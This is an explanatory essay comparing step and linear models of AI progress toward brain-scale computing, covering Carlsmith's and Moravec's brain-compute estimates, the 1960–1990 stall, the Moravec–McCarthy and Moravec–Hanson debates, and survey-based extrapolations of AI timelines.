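# Step and Linear Models of Progress toward Brain-Scale AI, and What a Stall Would Say about Timing

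## What is brain-scale AI, and what do the step and linear models claim?

Brain-scale AI is AI that uses about as much computing power as the human brain. Human-level AI, by contrast, can do nearly all mental work about as well as people can. Forecasters have long used estimates of when brain-scale AI will arrive to predict when human-level AI will. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tracked the growth of computer hardware and estimated when it would match the brain's computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and held that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines develop. Both men acknowledged that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software.

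People who agree that computing power matters still disagree about how AI will progress toward brain scale. According to the step model, AI can do little until some input, usually computing power, crosses a threshold, and then its ability rises quickly. According to the linear model, ability improves steadily on some stated measure, so the past rate of improvement predicts when brain-scale AI will arrive.

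### Connections, speed and learning

"Brain-scale" can refer to size, usually measured by the number of connections. In the brain, these are synapses, the junctions across which neurons, the brain's signalling cells, pass signals to one another. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ (150 trillion) in total. Other estimates run up to 10¹⁵. Artificial neural networks instead have parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest current networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, which nobody has shown, those networks are 100 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain.

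The word can also mean speed, the number of operations per second while the system runs. Operations are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s means FLOP per second.

Another measure is the total computation used in learning, which for an AI system is its training compute. Training takes far more computation than running the system. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. For a person, a rough equivalent is the brain's speed multiplied by the length of childhood and youth. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters use figures like this, known as biological anchors, to guess how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI.

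A machine can fall short of the brain on one of these measures and exceed it on another. The largest networks have fewer connections than a brain, but they train on much more text than a person encounters. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while these networks train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, at least 10,000 times as many.

### How fast is the brain?

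The most detailed answer comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can, given the right software.

Carlsmith's preferred method estimates the figure from the brain's parts. Some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive an electrical pulse, or spike, between 0.1 and 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. Reproducing the effect of one event takes 1 FLOP on the simplest account, while 100 FLOP allows for learning and other complications. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method also has to account for when each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. Common models of this take between 100 and 1,000,000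 FLOP/s per neuron, which also gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Other methods serve as rough checks. Scaling up from artificial networks that recognise images, assuming they do some share of the visual cortex's work, gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain's energy use gives a looser upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information, so an ideal computer using the same power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain need not compute in that way, and Carlsmith does not treat the limit as firm.

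Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. For one kind of brain model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, Carlsmith assigns a probability of about 15% to a requirement below 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% to 10¹³–10¹⁵, 30% to 10¹⁵–10¹⁷, 20% to 10¹⁷–10²¹, and 5% to anything higher.

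Uncertainty about the number of neurons explains little of this range. Goriely (2024) showed in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the standard figure of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains, and that the data support averages from 61 to 99 billion. Those averages differ by a factor of less than two, while the full range spans a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of synapses and how often they receive spikes accounts for a factor of 100. The rest comes from not knowing which details of the brain matter to what it does. If a model must update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. One artificial network closely imitates a single neuron, and running a copy for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

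Such estimates can also be too high. Carlsmith applies the same parts-counting method to the V100, an Nvidia graphics chip. Counting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴. Someone who used this method without knowing how the chip worked would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000, and neuroscientists are in a somewhat similar position with the brain.

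Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹⁶ as its central value and reports a spread of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in the literature. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, largely because it uses the maximum rate at which neurons could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith uses an average of once a second or less. Much larger figures are usually estimates of something else, such as the requirements for emulation, which means copying the brain's own workings at some chosen level of detail. For emulation, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from a 2008 study.

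Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of what would suffice, and the minimum could be much lower. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Having enough hardware also doesn't produce the software. A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so $100,000 bought enough chips to match the central estimate of the brain's speed, leaving aside memory and the links between chips, but nobody had a human-level program to run on them. Any step model that bases its threshold on running speed alone has to account for this, which is one reason to consider training compute as well.

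### Three curves

A forecast that starts from computing power and ends with machines doing people's work passes through three relationships, each with its own shape.

One is computing power over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), researchers at the US policy institute RAND, report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the training compute of leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Another is ability as a function of computing power, or how much better a system gets with ten times as much. The last is usefulness as a function of ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when products contain it and when it changes the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity.

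Chess shows how steady progress on one measure can produce a sudden change in another. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump larger than ten years of earlier progress; the most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. The same group found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman. Computing power grew exponentially over much of that time. Moravec attributes most of the improvement to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine.

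The results of games against people changed much faster. *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andy Jones, who puts the programs' gain at 50 Elo points a year and says that grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against computers to losing 90% within ten years. By the Elo formula, that change would take somewhat longer. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the programs had to gain about 760 points, which takes about 15 years at that rate. Still, a person deciding whether to ask a grandmaster or a program for the best move would have switched within a small part of those 49 years, with no jump in the programs' strength.

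### The two models

The step and linear models are claims about how ability depends on computing power. They don't directly describe how fast computing power grows or how soon anyone finds the results useful.

In its common form, the linear model holds that every tenfold increase in computing power, C, adds about the same amount of ability, A:

A = a + b × log₁₀ C

Because C grows exponentially, A then rises linearly over time, and a forecaster can estimate the years remaining by dividing the distance left by the yearly gain. The best support comes from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction errors shrink by a regular fraction each time training compute grows by a given factor. But prediction error is only a proxy for ability, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasters who extrapolate assume that progress is continuous, so they cannot predict a breakthrough or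 a plateau.

The step model holds that ability stays near the bottom while computing power grows through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that most of the rise then happens within one or two of them, around a threshold C*. A single formula can describe this shape and a gentler one, with ability running from 0 to 1:

A = 1 / (1 + (C*/C)ᵏ)

The number k sets how steeply ability rises with computing power. If k is 2, ability climbs from 10% to 90% within about one order of magnitude of computing power, which takes less than a year and a half when computing power grows fivefold a year. If k is 0.2, the same climb takes nearly ten orders of magnitude and about 14 years, and the middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The step and linear models therefore differ partly in degree. The difference is clearest below the threshold. With a hundredth of the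 threshold's computing power, ability is 0.01% if k is 2 and 28% if k is 0.2.

The way a history is drawn can hide this difference. An ordinary scale gives equal space to equal amounts, and a logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples. Suppose that a computer becomes ten times faster every five years and reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in year 25:

| Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | Logarithmic scale: tenfold gains so far | Ordinary scale: share of 10¹⁵ |
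|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 10¹¹ | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10¹² | 2 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 10¹³ | 3 | 1% |
| 20 | 10¹⁴ | 4 | 10% |
| 25 | 10¹⁵ | 5 | 100% |

The machine improves at the same percentage rate throughout. By year 20 it has covered four fifths of the distance on the logarithmic scale but only a tenth on the ordinary one. It covers the last half of the ordinary distance in the final 18 months.

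Ability has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious which column a forecaster should use. If each tenfold gain in computing power adds an equal amount of skill, ability follows the logarithmic column and the linear model looks right. If a machine with a tenth of the brain's speed has only a tenth of its ability, the ordinary column is the better guide, and people will experience something very like a step. Anyone using the linear model therefore has to specify the measure. Evidence for a threshold, as opposed to a choice of scale, would be a long stretch in which each tenfold gain in computing power added almost no ability, followed by one that added a great deal.

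### Three kinds of stall

In an ability stall, AI stops improving even though computing power and research effort keep growing. Clear cases are hard to find. A commenter on the forum post *Will the journey from here to AGI feature “aha” moments?* points to a flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, on a graph by the evaluation group METR. The graph tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so this is only a possible case of an ability stall. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects a more lasting stall of this kind because he thinks language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan.

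In an input stall, the computing power available to AI stops growing or grows much more slowly. Moravec's example is 1960 to 1990, when the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers moved to cheaper machines about as fast as the machines improved.

In a measurement stall, AI keeps improving but tests or public releases no longer show it. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024, while human experts score about 90%. Later models had little room to raise their scores, however much better they were. A company can also have AI capabilities that outsiders have not yet seen.

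What a stall implies about timing depends on the model, because the two models base their forecasts on different evidence. A forecaster using the linear model calculates the arrival date from the recent pace of improvement, so a stall changes the main evidence for the forecast. A forecaster using the step model calculates the date from how far computing power is from a threshold and how fast it is approaching it. This forecaster expects little improvement in ability before the threshold, so a stall can be consistent with the forecast.

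## Why did AI seem to stand still between 1960 and 1990?

In the 1950s, the pioneers of AI expected computers to outdo people at reasoning as thoroughly as they already did at arithmetic. Thirty years later, mobile robots still could not reliably cross a room. Moravec, who built robots through much of that period, blamed a shortage of computing power, while John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, blamed a shortage of ideas. The disagreement matters for timing because forecasters can estimate when hardware will reach a given level, but not when someone will come up with a missing idea.

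### From the retina to the brain

Moravec first had to show how far computers fell short. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Each of its million output fibres signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

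100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If it does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check adds little support for the estimate, because there is no independent evidence for that fraction. A tenth would imply a brain of 30 million MIPS, and a thousandth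 3 billion.

Moravec reasoned that a humanlike machine makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person, and he set the cost of its "brain" at $1,000. The computation that a given sum could buy grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, between 17 and 18 doublings short of brain scale. Computers would reach that scale around 2016 if they doubled every year, around 2024 if every 18 months, and around 2033 if every two years. Moravec expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s.

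The journal also published other researchers' objections and Moravec's answers, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could stand in for the brain, because the retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg also preferred to compare the two by number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. Sandberg concluded that the estimate of 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too low, but a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate, to between 1 and 10 million MIPS.

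Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the cortex, was higher. The cortex's neurons form about 10⁸ columns, small groups that act as units, with about 10¹⁴ links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because a given amount of tissue places about the same demand on the body whether it forms one large neuron or two small ones. He granted that his estimate from the retina could be too high, if evolution packed the retina more tightly than other tissue because vision matters so much, or too low, if the need to stay transparent limited how tightly it could be packed. He rejected signal counts altogether, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

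If one instruction is worth roughly one FLOP, both Moravec's figure and Sandberg's higher one fall within the range that Carlsmith reached 22 years later. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, which is less than seven years of growth if computing power doubles every year, so the projected date of brain-scale computing is much less sensitive to the brain estimate than the estimate's uncertainty suggests.

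### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If AI needs 100 million MIPS, programs stuck at 1 MIPS should not achieve much. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used got cheaper instead of faster:

| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
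| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s, the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Then the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, and military research funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. When funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, more groups were sharing it. Moravec (1998) writes in *The big freeze* that splitting the money this way absorbed the gains in efficiency. Researchers got their own machines instead of queuing for a shared one, but each program had no more computing power than before.

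Money was only part of the reason. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec noted that the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as the standard AI machine. He thought his colleagues ignored the gap partly out of wishful thinking and partly out of fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the computing power that AI programs used hardly changed. An observer who saw the general growth and AI's little progress could easily have concluded, wrongly, that computing power did not help. A forecaster who wants to know whether computing power improves AI has to measure the power that AI systems use.

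Progress after 1990 supports Moravec. The power available to an AI program began roughly doubling each year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Programs began to transcribe continuous speech and learn unfamiliar typefaces, and robots drove across the country. In 1996, a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

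During the freeze, chess programs kept getting faster while most of AI did not, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs' ratings rose throughout. In 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a machine about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers. The chess record is the best evidence that a shortage of computing power caused the stall, but chess is a favourable case. It also attracted talented programmers, and a chess program can use a faster machine to look further ahead and play better. Many other tasks offer no such simple way to use extra speed.

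### The rising flood

Moravec expected AI to become useful gradually as computing power grew, rather than all at once at 100 million MIPS. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, which the water covered in the middle of the twentieth century. Chess and theorem proving are the foothills, which it had reached by the 1990s. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks.

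Moravec could match abilities to measured computing power in one small area, computer vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complex grey patch, as guided missiles do, and at 100 it could follow a road. Moravec judged 1,000 MIPS enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 enough to pick out objects in clutter. Each tenfold gain in computing power brought another ability, which fits the linear model on a logarithmic scale.

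In this picture, each task has its own hardware threshold, and crossing one can look sudden to the people who do that task. If the thresholds are spread over many orders of magnitude, overall ability still rises gradually. It would rise in a step only if most tasks had about the same threshold. The 100 million MIPS figure is the threshold for the most demanding tasks, so much of AI's usefulness should arrive earlier.

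Robots reached animal-level competence more slowly than Moravec forecast. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold gain in computing power to make reptile-like robots possible within a decade. In 1998 he forecast lizard-like competence for 2010. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, compared the billion operations a second aboard his company's self-steering vehicles to the brainpower of a guppy. His dates for when machines would match the hardest human abilities also varied. In the 1998 paper he predicted this "within another half century", or by about 2050, while in the published exchange he spoke of AI around 2020.

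### Were ideas missing instead?

McCarthy had rejected the hardware argument from the start. In 1976, Moravec circulated an essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, which held that AI's progress had been disappointing because computers were a million times too slow. He compared the field to early aviation, in which weak engines made aircraft design heartbreaking work, and said that with enough power anything will fly. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) answered that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. McCarthy thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest route might still include the millionfold increase.

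McCarthy also proposed a test of whether vision lacked only speed. If it did, it should be possible to write a slow program that could see, because a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can if it has enough time and memory. By Moravec's figures, the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to an image, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one of them to a million-point picture. Processing one picture fully would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy asked where the slow program was.

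This objection defeats the simplest version of the hardware argument, because nobody had a program that would have worked on a faster machine. But Moravec's essay also claimed that fast machines help researchers find such programs by letting them try competing schemes and compare the results. At 44 hours a picture, a hundred trials take half a year. So when researchers find their ideas by experiment, slow computers can be the reason they seem short of ideas.

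McCarthy held to his view for three decades. By Moravec's account, he joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of when human-level AI would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and said that neither a further thousandfold gain in speed nor bigger neural networks would be enough. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still believed that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needed enormous computation to match a person, its designers did not understand the task. In his view, Deep Blue was one such program, and the Go programs of the time were weak because computation could not make up for the missing understanding.

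In *Ripples and Puddles*, his most direct reply, Moravec conceded that existing hardware might conceivably be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data a second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the day before they had interpreted any of it. Memory was also too limited. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, roughly the text of two novels, and disks offered more storage but were slow. It is hard to see how such a machine could have given any program quick access to a person's everyday knowledge.

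McCarthy's answer about neural networks now looks the weakest of his answers, since the leading AI systems use networks far larger than any that existed in 2004. But this does not settle why AI seemed to stand still before 1990, because as networks grew, researchers also changed how they learn and how they are built.

If the computers of 1977 were already fast enough, as the missing-ideas view holds, then by 2007 the world had an enormous hardware overhang, meaning computing power beyond what existing algorithms could use well. The right idea would then have produced human-level AI almost at once, on machines people already owned, though McCarthy did not stress this implication. His position is therefore a kind of step model too, with a threshold in knowledge instead of computing power. A forecaster who holds it can learn very little from a stall, because the years before the idea look the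 same however far away it is.

### Hanson's objections and the staffing scenarios

Hanson, an economist, pressed Moravec on two weaknesses. The first was that Moravec had drawn his examples of progress that tracked hardware from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computer speed, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. They attributed their slow progress to how much people still had to encode, and faster machines might not speed up that work at all.

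Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. Most human intelligence is unconscious, he argued, and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether hardware would also determine how quickly machines acquired that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vast computing power, but maintained that under current conditions computing power was the limit. He could cite robots as evidence, but had no comparable evidence for the knowledge-heavy fields.

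Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depends on the computing power available to each researcher, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving their machines to the rest. Moravec estimated that moving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have gained about seven years, but that the field would probably have lost 90% of its funding. Hanson pointed out that even then each remaining researcher would have had more computing power than before.

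Moravec responded with a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation provides 100 MIPS in year 1, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the price of computing halves every year. That is a millionfold gap, or about 20 doublings. In each scenario the remaining researchers share the original computing budget of $100 million a year. The last column multiplies staff by years:

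| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Baseline | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | 140 |

Concentrating the machines on ten people brings the hardware forward by six years but cuts the research effort by more than 99%. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Discoveries depend partly on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. Even if the ten succeeded, each AI would cost $10 million a year to run in year 14, so few people could afford one.

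Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without what economists call a production function, in this case a formula for how many successful trials a year a given number of researchers achieves with machines of a given speed. Without one, nobody could say which scenario would finish first. He also drew out the awkward consequence that, if research worked equally well however many people did it at once, the best plan would be to stop immediately and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

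Moravec did not think that would work, and his reasons weaken the case for a sudden arrival. If researchers need years of trial and error, and can do it only on machines fast enough to run the trials, then software lags behind hardware. Work would remain after hardware crossed the threshold, and the model does not specify how long it would take. Neither man had data to estimate this, and the freeze could not provide any because computing power per program barely changed during it.

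### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Moravec's earlier hardware forecasts had been too optimistic. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a machine to match the brain in about ten years. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s within a decade. By the mid-1980s, a 1-MIPS workstation still cost about $10,000, so a million dollars bought about a hundred. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose, from 10¹² operations a second in the early 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in 1998.

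Moravec's 1998 forecast did much better. It spanned five orders of magnitude, and in the decade he named, hardware came within about a factor of two of his target of 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that by the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. For $1,000, that is about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ on 8-bit ones. The figure for graphics cards is similar. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* charts data in which the best card of 2022 provided more than 50 billion 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, or about 0.5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000.

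The figures somewhat overstate how well Moravec did. They are theoretical peaks, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cautions, and they leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. The chips also specialise in one kind of arithmetic. Moravec himself rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but a thousand MIPS for anything else. And $1,000 is not enough to buy a leading AI chip. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025.

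Home computer hardware has recently become more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reported that price for Nvidia's best gaming card. A $1,000 home computer with Moravec's 100 million MIPS is close, but a buyer in late 2026 would struggle to build one.

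The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hans Moravec*, judged that Moravec's 1988 forecast of processing power for 2010 was almost exactly right, yet human-level AI did not arrive that year. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹³ operations a second. Their owners used them for other work, so they did not fairly test what such a machine could do after years of AI research. Still, as with the V100 chips of 2020, enough running speed did not bring human-level AI by itself.

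Moravec had seen part of the reason. In his 1998 paper, large computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, would process the training data, and the robots would receive copies of the result. On that plan, a $1,000 brain is useful only after someone has paid for a much larger computer to train it.

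## What does a straight-line extrapolation of past progress predict?

The linear model needs a measure of how far AI has come, and one source is the judgment of people who have watched a field for a long time. Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec in 1998, offered such a judgment in 2012, just after returning to a conference on probability in AI. He had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in the previous twenty years the area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

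The forecast then takes one division:

total years = 20 / fraction covered in 20 years

If AI research covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI every 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years. At 5%, it takes 400. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. His later book *The Age of Em* estimates that half of AI's subfields will take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI will take longer because it would need most of them.

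### Who answers the question

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about fifteen experts. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers by name, and they varied enormously. Melanie Mitchell said analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Thore Husfeldt thought human-understandable explanation had come less than 0.5% of the way, which at that pace implies more than 4,000 years in total. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

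AI Impacts also had a larger sample. Its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both sets of answers, assuming that the average past pace continues and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield gets there:

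| Sample | Responses | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

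The same method gives dates more than three centuries apart. Some of the difference comes from the choice of fields, since Hanson's sample included areas such as knowledge representation that the 2016 survey did not. But even within the 2016 survey, the dates depend heavily on the researcher's experience, and acceleration can explain why. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout would accurately report 10% in twenty years, which leaves 180 years to go at that pace. One who was there only for the last five years would accurately report that the field covered about 8% of the distance remaining when they arrived, which leaves only 56 years.

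In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question in Hanson's sample. If the acceleration continues, even the newcomers' dates are too late. AI Impacts also raises the alternative that newcomers overrate the progress they have just seen.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson trusted veteran researchers over newcomers. He argued that veterans know how many kinds of task remain and which simplifications made possible a success such as AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. Newcomers, he said, see the success and think the field is close to its goal. He also distrusted researchers' direct forecasts, which tend to give dates 40 or 50 years ahead, because people give much later dates when asked when most workers will lose their jobs.

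Hanson's forecast of a long wait depends on the linear model of progress being right, as well as on the percentages. If AI could instead arrive in a single leap at any moment, an average wait of two centuries would still mean a 1 in 200 chance every year, which he granted would be enough to justify preparing now. But he thought innovation mostly consists of many small advances, so a field less than halfway there has a much lower chance of finishing in the next few years.

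### What "the same pace" includes

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Mark Xu published an objection to the 372-year figure, based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who also studies AI's long-term prospects. The percentages describe a period in which the computing power available to AI grew about a thousandfold. Extrapolating the past pace therefore means assuming that this growth will continue, and 372 years of it would produce an absurd amount of computing power.

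They worked it out from two trends. The price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, so over 372 years it falls by a factor of 10⁴⁸. If spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, it rises by a factor of about 10⁵. Together these multiply training compute by 10⁵³. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the largest run in 2393 would use:

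10²³ × 10⁵³ = 10⁷⁶ FLOP

This figure is cautious because it omits the recent surge in spending on large models. Physical limits would end the trend long before 2393, as Xu and Shulman acknowledge. An ideal computer running on all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could erase only about 10⁵⁵ bits. Evolution produced human intelligence using a small part of that energy, so a method that needs 10⁷⁶ FLOP would have to be vastly less efficient than evolution.

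A defender could answer that evolution was lucky. Perhaps intelligence almost never arises, and people find themselves on one of the rare planets where it did. Xu and Shulman doubt that evolution needed that much luck, given when the steps toward intelligence occurred and how often similar abilities evolved independently.

The same arithmetic gives about 10⁴³ FLOP for the 142-year estimate. Xu and Shulman call this more arguable but still extremely high, since it amounts to a search the size of evolution's with no benefit from deliberate design. The 36-year estimate gives only about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is not absurd. Its weakness is that the 2016 respondents had seen the largest training runs grow about tenfold a year, partly through rising budgets, and that growth can't continue for three decades.

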